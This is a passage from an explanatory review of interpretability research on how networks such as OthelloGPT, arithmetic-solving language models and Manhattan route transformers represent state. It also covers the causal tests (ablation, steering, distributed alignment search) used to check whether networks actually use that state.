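The encoding also reflects the layout of the board. The 192 probe directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, share structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe from one vector per square and one per label. It reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as a probe that learns each direction separately. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, many more than in two control experiments. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes with these vectors.

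The network may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had every legal move right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got every square right. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler rule.

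### One rule on one position

An Othello game that opens C5, C4, B3, B4, B5, A4 illustrates a local rule. Letters give the row, from the top, and numbers give the column. Black (●) moves first, so White (○) plays the sixth move, A4.

```
      Before A4         After A4
      3  4  5           3  4  5
  A   ·  ·  ·           ·  ○  ·
  B   ●  ●  ●           ●  ○  ●
  C   ·  ○  ●           ·  ○  ●
  D   ·  ○  ●           ·  ○  ●
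  E   ·  ○  ●           ·  ○  ●
```

White's new disc traps the black disc on B4, which turns white. Black moves next, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all "yours".

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of the network, traces a rule that gives this answer. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the rule shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It works in three steps:

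1. A neuron in the first layer responds to the move A4 and helps to activate a neuron in the second layer.
2. Attention heads pass along whether anyone has already played B4. If not, another first-layer neuron suppresses the one in the second layer.
3. If the second-layer neuron is active, it adds a vector to the activations that makes all three squares look more like "yours" to the probes.

The rule gives the correct answer here, but it doesn't check the colours of B4 and C4. A disc on A4 might instead capture discs along its row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. Across 50 games, the neuron correctly stayed inactive in six where B4 or C4 was empty. In seven others, at least one of those squares was "mine", and the neuron shifted its encoding the wrong way. Later layers corrected every error by the fifth layer.

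The network probably uses whether a square is occupied as a proxy for its colour because it hasn't yet computed all the colours. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer, while the encoding of colours kept improving for several more layers.

This rule is only a small part of that calculation. In the game that led to its discovery, the second-layer neuron supplied about 37% of the change in C4's encoding between the first two layers, and the signal from A4 supplied about 60% of that neuron's activation. A4's signal through this neuron therefore accounted for about 22% of the change (0.37 × 0.60).

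The case study was part of a 2024 project. Its researchers concluded that the network probably computes the board by adding up many such rules, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm. A general procedure should work when shifted elsewhere on the board, and the A4 rule didn't. The researchers also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. These could serve as true heuristics, since a corner is more likely to be a legal move late in a game, but the number of moves doesn't make it legal.

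### Rules for legal moves

Rules that find legal moves from a board state the model has already computed can be more reliable. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron in the sixth layer that activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", which makes the model more likely to predict F2. F2 is always legal in that situation.

Each such pattern consists of an empty square, a direction, and a specific number of opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. In total, 960 patterns fit on the board, counting all 60 squares where players can move. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a network with a reliable neuron for each pattern would apply this part of the rules perfectly. Each layer of the Othello network has 2,048 neurons of the relevant kind, which is more than enough for one per pattern.

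Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

When the researchers replaced such neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. It did much worse when they replaced the activations with their average values. The neurons therefore matter to the network's predictions, and the trees capture most of what they contribute.

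A more precise test switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 legal. The researchers tested moves to 48 non-central squares. As a control, they used positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of cases, compared with 8% in the control positions, which supports the rules the trees found. But in the other 66% of cases the move kept more than 10% of its probability, so either the trees had missed some relevant neurons or the network had other ways to find the move.

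*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) also gives mild evidence against explaining the whole network this way. Maar tested whether individual neurons detect which discs a move flips. Each proposed rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. Maar found neurons that seemed to match many of these rules, then replaced the activations of all other neurons with averages. In the earlier layers, leaving the matching neurons intact gave no better predictions of the flips than replacing every neuron's activations.

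This result doesn't rule out local rules. Maar tested only one family of them, checked only one example thoroughly, and warns of a possible bug in the code. The network might also spread each rule across several neurons, in which case keeping only the best matches would fail.

Maar also found that many attention heads seem to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc there. Approximating the heads this way correctly predicted the colours after the attention step for about 82% of occupied squares. The network may therefore combine a general way of carrying colours forward with local rules for updating them.

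### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and altered versions to test whether a network encodes each game's board separately, as we might expect if it learned separate local rules for each game. In one version, NoMidFlip, only the outermost two discs in a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can produce a different board than in standard Othello.

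The network mostly shared one encoding between the games. Edits that used one game's probe worked nearly as well on the other game's board. The encodings differed mainly for squares where the two games were likely to disagree. A few components in the fourth and fifth layers controlled which rules the network followed. After a list of moves that was legal in both games, the network considered some next moves that were legal in only one, and 48% of the probability it gave those moves went to the ones legal in standard Othello. Steering the components raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction.

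A shared encoding shows that a network's representations can be more unified than the rules that produce them. The network may still lack a general algorithm for computing the board, because local rules for both games could write to the same directions.

Another version of Othello, DelFlank, gives some evidence about rare situations. Trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own colour, so random DelFlank games soon contain moves that are illegal in standard Othello. Of 20 million training games, only about 19 would still be legal under both sets of rules after ten moves, and at most one after twelve. On longer sequences that were legal under both, probes were about 99% accurate for the standard board but only 67% for the DelFlank board.

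The network correctly favoured standard Othello, since such a sequence almost certainly came from that game. But its encoding of the DelFlank board was accurate in ordinary DelFlank games and became poor on sequences like this one, where accuracy did almost nothing to reduce the training loss.

### Arithmetic in language models

Similar rules appear in large language models, where they are harder to study because nobody can list everything a model uses its neurons for. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to give the answer as a single token, without writing out any working.

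In the smaller Llama 3 model, attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on prompts it normally answered correctly. One of these neurons activates strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when it has a certain pattern of digits, or when both numbers in the sum are the same.

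Rules like these can together produce an exact answer by each raising the scores of certain numbers. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. Without the third rule, 158, 168 and 178 would tie.

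Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator as matching at least one such rule. This figure is generous, because the match only had to exceed 60% and the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons. Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. When all the neurons for one rule were switched off, accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. The effect was partial, as one would expect if several rules support each answer.

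They also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, which suggests that the rules were poorly calibrated for some sums.

Later work tested whether these neurons depend on how a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, although only about 31% of the shared neurons in the largest model matched exactly the same types of rule each time. Accuracy on multiplication still varied greatly:

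| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the largest model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

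They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in the same neurons, rather than from different neurons. That seems right, but these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations partly copies the answer. The experiment doesn't show why the activations were wrong. The model may have good rules for multiplication but fail to supply them with the right information when it processes a word problem.

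### When local rules are good enough

Many local rules may be close to the best solution for a network with a fixed number of layers. When a transformer processes the latest move, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. Computing the complete Othello board after each move by updating the previous one would therefore take at least one layer per move, but the network has eight layers and games last up to 60 moves.

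The models that tracked three objects avoided this problem by combining neighbouring actions, but Othello moves are harder to combine because which discs a move flips depends on the colours set by earlier moves. Estimating the board from partial information and correcting it in later layers is a reasonable alternative. Maar's probe results are consistent with this, since the board recovered from each layer was very accurate up to a certain move and less accurate after it.

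Finding legal moves is also naturally local. A computer program can check every square and direction in turn with one short loop, but a network that checks them all at once needs something like a separate copy of the test for each square. Someone examining its neurons individually would find hundreds of small rules, even if together they implemented the general rule exactly. Interpretable neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a general algorithm.

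The disadvantage is that training has to teach each copy separately, so a network might have a reliable neuron for the common pattern and a poor one for the rare pattern. A person who understands how to capture one disc can also capture six. This problem seems more likely to affect arithmetic. As Nikankin and colleagues point out, heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves on a board, but no single heuristic is likely to work for every sum.

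To show that local rules make a network brittle, researchers would need to use the rules to predict where it will fail. For Othello, they could look for legal games in which several rules like the A4 rule are wrong at once, or in which a move is legal only because it captures a long line of discs. The network should predict illegal moves more often in those cases than in equally rare positions where the rules work.

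None of these Othello studies ran such a test or searched for failures as Balogh and Jelasity did in chess. The A4 rule's errors disappeared in later layers, and the network made very few mistakes in ordinary random games. Maar measured an error rate of 0.007% over 1,024 games, or about four illegal predictions, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The automated search is also least informative about long captures, because a tree with four questions can't check every disc in a long line.

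The arithmetic studies come closer, because the models fail on ordinary problems and their accuracy changes when the same sum appears in another format. But the failures that Nikankin and colleagues examined did not come from missing rules, and those that Naganna and colleagues examined may arise before the model starts the arithmetic. Both studies also used fairly old models that had to answer in one step, so the results may not apply to models that write out their working.

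A more direct approach starts with the task instead of the neurons. Suppose a model has to pick the greater of two lengths. "Choose the larger number" is wrong for 900 metres and 1 kilometre, while "choose the larger unit" is wrong for 3,000 metres and 2 kilometres. The correct rule gets both right, so a model's answers to many such questions can help show which rule it follows. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines the candidate rules without reference to any model's neurons, then measures how well each one predicts the model's answers and its responses to interventions. Heuristics about numbers and units explained the models' behaviour.

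## Causal use: what editing the activations shows

A probe can recover the state from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. Testing whether the network uses it requires a causal intervention, such as removing information from the activations (ablation), pushing them in a chosen direction (steering), or replacing them with activations from another input (interchange intervention).

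### Removing and pushing

Ablation replaces some activations with values that carry no information about the current input, such as zeros, averages or random noise. If the network then does worse, it presumably depended on the information in the original activations.

The result of an edit can depend on what replaces the original activations. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested a chess model that does part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Before choosing a move, the model feeds several of these "latent thoughts" back into itself as input. After reinforcement learning, 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing every thought with the same vector on every board, or with matched random noise, made no detectable difference. Removing the thoughts did slight damage, but replacing them with exact zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9%.

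The result with the fixed vector shows that the model hardly needed the information its thoughts contained about the board. Performance probably collapsed with zeros because the later layers cannot process a vector of zeros, which they would never normally receive. Someone who had tried only zeros could have wrongly concluded that the model relied heavily on its thoughts.

Steering adds a vector to the activations. Karvonen, for example, subtracted a probe's vector for a chess piece. Another common choice of vector is the difference between the average activations for two classes of input. Steering is usually a more specific test than ablation, because the experimenter has to predict what the new output will be, not just that it will get worse. However, the experimenter also has to choose how large a vector to add.

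### Swapping one variable

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of a model's activations with those it produced on another real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We store some of the activations from that run and insert them when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If it then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", those activations carry information that it uses to name the city. The Colosseum sentence is called the base and the Eiffel Tower sentence the source.

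Copying all of a layer's activations moves everything they encode. To test one variable, we need to copy only the part that encodes it, which is often spread over many neurons. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap as

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

Here r_base and r_source are the two inputs' activations at the same layer, and the rows of the matrix Q are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying activations by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The new activations therefore match the source along the chosen directions and the base in every direction perpendicular to them.

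For example, suppose one layer of a network for the bracket task has three activations: the lowest count plus the final count, the lowest count minus the final count, and the highest count. The lowest and highest counts include the zero at the start.

| String | Lowest count | Final count | Highest count | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` (base) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| `())(` (source) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (−1, −1, 1) |

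The lowest count is encoded along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) rather than in any single activation, because adding the first two activations cancels the final count. With this direction as Q, the swap changes the base's activations from (0, 0, 2) to (−1, −1, 2), which encode a lowest count of −1 and the same final count of 0. If the network checks nesting, its answer should change from "nested" to "not nested".

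To swap the final count instead, we use the direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0). Both strings have a final count of 0, so this swap doesn't change the activations and shouldn't change the answer. If the network only compares the totals of opening and closing brackets, neither swap should change its answer.

### Learning which directions to swap

In a real network, nobody knows Q in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it in four steps:

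1. Write down an algorithm that the network might be using, such as "answer 'nested' if the lowest count is at least zero and the final count is zero".
2. Choose many pairs of base and source. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if one of its variables, such as the lowest count, had the source's value.
3. Make the swap with the current Q and let the network finish its computation. Adjust Q by gradient descent to raise the probability of the algorithm's answer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
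4. Test the final Q on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested).

### Pairs on which the state and the proxy disagree

A proxy can get a perfect IIA. Suppose an experimenter has only strings on which the two bracket rules agree, and uses DAS to look for a variable that means "properly nested". If the network only compares totals, DAS can find a direction that means "equal numbers". Copying it from `(()(` into `(())` changes the answer to "not nested", and copying it the other way changes it to "nested". Every swap matches the nesting hypothesis. The network does use this direction, but the experimenter has mislabeled it as "properly nested".

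The string `())(` would reveal the mistake because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. Copying a "properly nested" variable from it into `(())` should change the answer, but copying an "equal numbers" variable does not.

An interchange intervention can therefore distinguish state from proxy only when the two hypotheses predict different answers after the swap. If their predictions differ on only 50 of 1,000 pairs, a network that relies entirely on the proxy still gets an IIA of 95% for the state hypothesis. It is better to report the score for those 50 pairs separately.

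An edit can distinguish the nesting rule from the equal-numbers rule even if both give the same answer for the source string. Both rules reject `()))`, whose lowest and final counts are both −2. If we copy only its lowest count into the activations for `(())`, they encode a lowest count of −2 and a final count of 0. The nesting rule then gives "not nested", while the equal-numbers rule still gives "nested". An experimenter can therefore test which rule the network uses with only familiar strings, although the edited activations contain a combination of counts that never occurred in training.

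### When a network implements an algorithm

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The network's activations must translate into the algorithm's variables, and editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding edit in the algorithm.

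The main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a hand-built network, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches".

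Trained networks rarely keep each variable in a separate group of neurons. Earlier work on a network that had learned this task found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but did find matching directions after rotating the activation space. DAS searches for such a rotation.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a very limited kind of translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

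- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted translation can supply the algorithm's answers itself. Since each input produces different activations, the translation can identify the base and the source, look up the algorithm's answer for that swap, and choose activations that produce it. The same problem arises when a lookup table is used to read a world model from a network. In the bracket task, a network that only compares totals gives the right answers on all strings where the two rules agree. If the network meets the other assumptions, some translation will make it appear to check nesting, even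 in swaps where the rules disagree.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex translation reached an IIA of over 80% for a network with random parameters. On a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, the translations reached 100% for Pythia language models with random parameters. They also did well on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

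Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow any translation, they learn almost nothing about the network from a success. They have not agreed on a limit between these two extremes.

One reply is that allowing only linear translations is a substantive hypothesis about how networks encode variables, and it can be false. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The restriction also makes the test harder to pass. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that a complex translation was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear ones rose roughly as the model learned the task. Linear translations are not completely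 reliable, however, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that even a very complicated translation shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that the translation explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. The theorem shows only that a translation exists for a given set of inputs, so it doesn't guarantee such predictions. When Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low.

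Both replies seem right, so an IIA is good evidence when the translation is linear, the test pairs differ substantially from those used to find the translation, and the same method fails on a network with random parameters. Huang and colleagues propose that variables found this way can also predict a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs, which is a separate question.

### Right answers from an unused pathway

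Even a linear swap can produce the predicted answer in the wrong way. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second, which could affect the output, is always zero.

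With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which has no component in the third unit. The source is larger by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit and reached the output through the second, which the network does not normally use.

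Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and once in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it changed the answer.

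| Activations swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that has no effect on the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction. Most of the effect also depended on a part of the direction that could not influence the output by itself. Both results fit the illusion, which depends on activation dimensions that have no effect on the layer's output. At least three quarters of this layer's dimensions are of that kind.

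Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects genuine variables. In the copying network, they remove the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights map to zero. Swapping along what is left gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction would count as an illusion under the test. However, they do not rescale the remaining vector to length one, as the formula for swapping along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in such a simple case, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions.

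The objection about GPT-2 is stronger. Wu and colleagues treat an IIA of 4% as a failure to find the variable, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled. Makelov and colleagues had explained in their original paper that they preferred to measure the change in the model's preference because several components often contribute to the same decision, so one that consistently removes half of the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. These criticisms don't rule out the mathematical possibility, but they leave the original evidence that it misleads researchers in practice fairly weak.

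### Activations outside their normal range

Edits can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, because they can create activations that no input would produce. The bracket swap above created such activations by combining a lowest count of −1, a final count of 0 and a highest count of 2, which a string needs at least six brackets to have. This combination is harmless here if the rest of the network ignores the highest count.

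In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common forms of steering and interchange intervention often move activations outside their normal range. They call this shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that real inputs do not.

One of their examples is a small circuit that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is zero for every real input in both classes. The difference between the average inputs of the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, but the third is now 0.5, so the circuit assigns the input to class A. The steering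 succeeds through a unit that no real input activates, so it doesn't show how the circuit recognises a real member of class A.

To measure how easily this can mislead researchers, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to check which successful edits depended on them.

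DAS often found these pathways. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, excluding a subtler type that kept each neuron within its normal range. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway. A high IIA therefore does not prove that a network normally uses the variable.

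One safeguard is to check that the edited activations resemble normal ones. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits changed the length of the activation vectors by no more than about 10%, within the variation between ordinary inputs. The edits also had an effect at only one position in the text, which is good evidence against general disruption but doesn't exclude a hidden pathway. In the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that edits that succeeded through planted pathways tended to produce activations closer to normal than edits that succeeded genuinely, perhaps because the pathways allowed small edits to change the answer.

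Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons to stay within their normal ranges and measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This identified most planted pathways well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 1.00, but it was unreliable for the subtle type, in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary edits depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. In one version of that test, 49 of its 154 successes on verbs looked suspicious. These figures suggest that the most visible kind of illusion is uncommon in ordinary use, at least on simple tasks. They provide little evidence about the subtle kind, since the same check detected at most 2.6% of the cases that Liu and Chen planted.

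Researchers can also try to prevent the problem by penalising DAS for producing unusual activations. Grant and colleagues' penalty applies when the edited activations are far from the average for real inputs with the intended values. In the bracket example, this is the average over strings with a lowest count of −1 and a final count of 0. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty brought the edited activations closer to normal ones without reducing the IIA. Liu and Chen applied a similar penalty to later layers of GPT-2. In the "he" or "she" task, nearly all DAS successes had come mainly through planted pathways, and the penalty cut that share to under 5%.

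### When an edit changes nothing

If an edit has no effect, the network may not use the variable, or the edit may have missed it. In Karvonen's smaller chess network, for example, editing the last layer barely changed the moves, but editing the fifth layer did change them.

An edit can also change too little of an encoding. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's attention heads. In the most important layer, swapping a direction within any single head gave an IIA of 0%, and swapping one across the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Swapping a direction in the layer's combined attention output gave about 48%. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

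Even when an edit removes information that the network usually relies on, the output may stay the same because later components that are normally inactive replace that information. A linear swap may also fail because the network encodes the variable non-linearly.

Before treating a failed edit as evidence, researchers need to show that the edit could have worked. Han and colleagues tried to steer language models towards a different final answer, but their method failed the validity checks they had set for it. They therefore did not treat the result as evidence that the models' answers were not yet determined, or as evidence against other researchers' successful steering.

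Experimenters can check an interchange intervention by starting with a swap that must succeed. They choose a source and a base with different answers and copy all of a layer's activations, at every position, from the source to the base. The network must give the source's answer, because the later layers receive the same activations they would have received from the source. The experimenters can then narrow the swap to one position, and after that to a few directions. If the swap works for the whole position but fails for the chosen directions, the network is using information at that position that the directions don't capture. That information may or may not be the variable in question, so the failure alone doesn't show that the network ignores the variable.

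## Changed inputs: the model of Manhattan's streets

A network that fails a distribution-shift test may lack a good representation of the state, or it may have one and misuse it. For example, the failures of a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan first seemed to show that it had learned an incoherent map, but a later study found a largely accurate map in its activations.

### Why legal next moves are a weak test

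Suppose a walker moves one step at a time along a row of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The state is the walker's position, and the only illegal moves are left from 1 and right from 5.

| Position | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal? | Is "right, right" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, right | yes | no |
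| 5 | left | yes | no |

The same moves are legal from positions 2 and 3, so checking only a network's next move can't show whether it distinguishes them. Checking two moves can, because "left, left" is legal from 3 but runs off the end from 2.

A program can even score well with no information about the position. If it always predicts "left", it is wrong only at position 1. A walker that chooses at random between its legal moves spends an eighth of its time there in the long run, so the program is right 87.5% of the time. With 501 positions, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

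Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a similar example based on Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. They also prove that a network that is right about every next move after every possible history has recovered the rules, since a sequence is legal exactly when each of its moves is. A network that scores just below 100% may not have recovered them, because its remaining errors may include every case in which the state matters. The chess models that an adversary drove into illegal moves also had nearly perfect average scores on ordinary games.

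### Comparing whole continuations

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata, suggests a stricter test. It implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them. (States that allow exactly the same sequences count as the same state.) Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary consists of sequences that are legal from both states until the last move, which is legal from only one. For positions 2 and 3, "left" and "right" are in the interior, while "left, left" and "right, left, left, left" are on the boundary.

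They use this idea to define two metrics. The compression metric takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one intersection, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction metric takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the continuations that the network allows after only one of them with those that are really possible after only one. Its recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and its precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

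A network can do well on one metric and badly on the other. The program that treats every move as legal has perfect compression, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. Suppose instead that every walk starts at position 3, and a network allows "left" unless the last two moves were both "left". The rule correctly forbids "left" after "left, left", which leads to position 1. But the network fails the compression test on "right, right, left, left" and "left, right, left, right", because both lead back to 3 and it allows "left" after only the second.

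Real networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%. To test compression, they sample 30 continuations after one history in a pair and check whether the network also allows every move in them after the other history. The pair fails if even one move is not allowed. This is a strict standard. If the continuations average 80 moves, each pair involves 2,400 comparisons, and about half of all pairs would fail if each comparison had an independent 0.03% chance of disagreement.

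### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They generated three sets of routes:

- shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides (120 million tokens)
- "noisy" shortest paths, which also allow for random traffic delays (1.7 billion tokens)
- random walks (4.7 billion tokens)

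Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions. The networks received no map and no names for the intersections along the way. The shortest-path network had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

All three networks did very well by ordinary measures. On new pairs of starting point and destination, more than 99% of their top predictions were legal turns, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

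The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The last three columns show how often the network still produced a valid route.

| Training routes | Position read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
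|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The networks trained on shortest paths hardly ever recovered when 10% of turns were detours. The random-walk network was much more robust, but it failed on about half the routes when 75% of turns were detours. Its distinction scores were nearly perfect, so the main evidence against it having learned an accurate model of the streets was its compression score and its behaviour under heavy detours.

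That compression score depends heavily on the 1% threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression rose to 0.79 while its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent. This is true if coherence requires perfect scores, but the random-walk network comes much closer to them at some thresholds than at others.

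### A map with impossible streets

To illustrate the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and followed each route on the real streets. When a route contained an illegal move, their algorithm added a false street in that direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection let the route continue longest.

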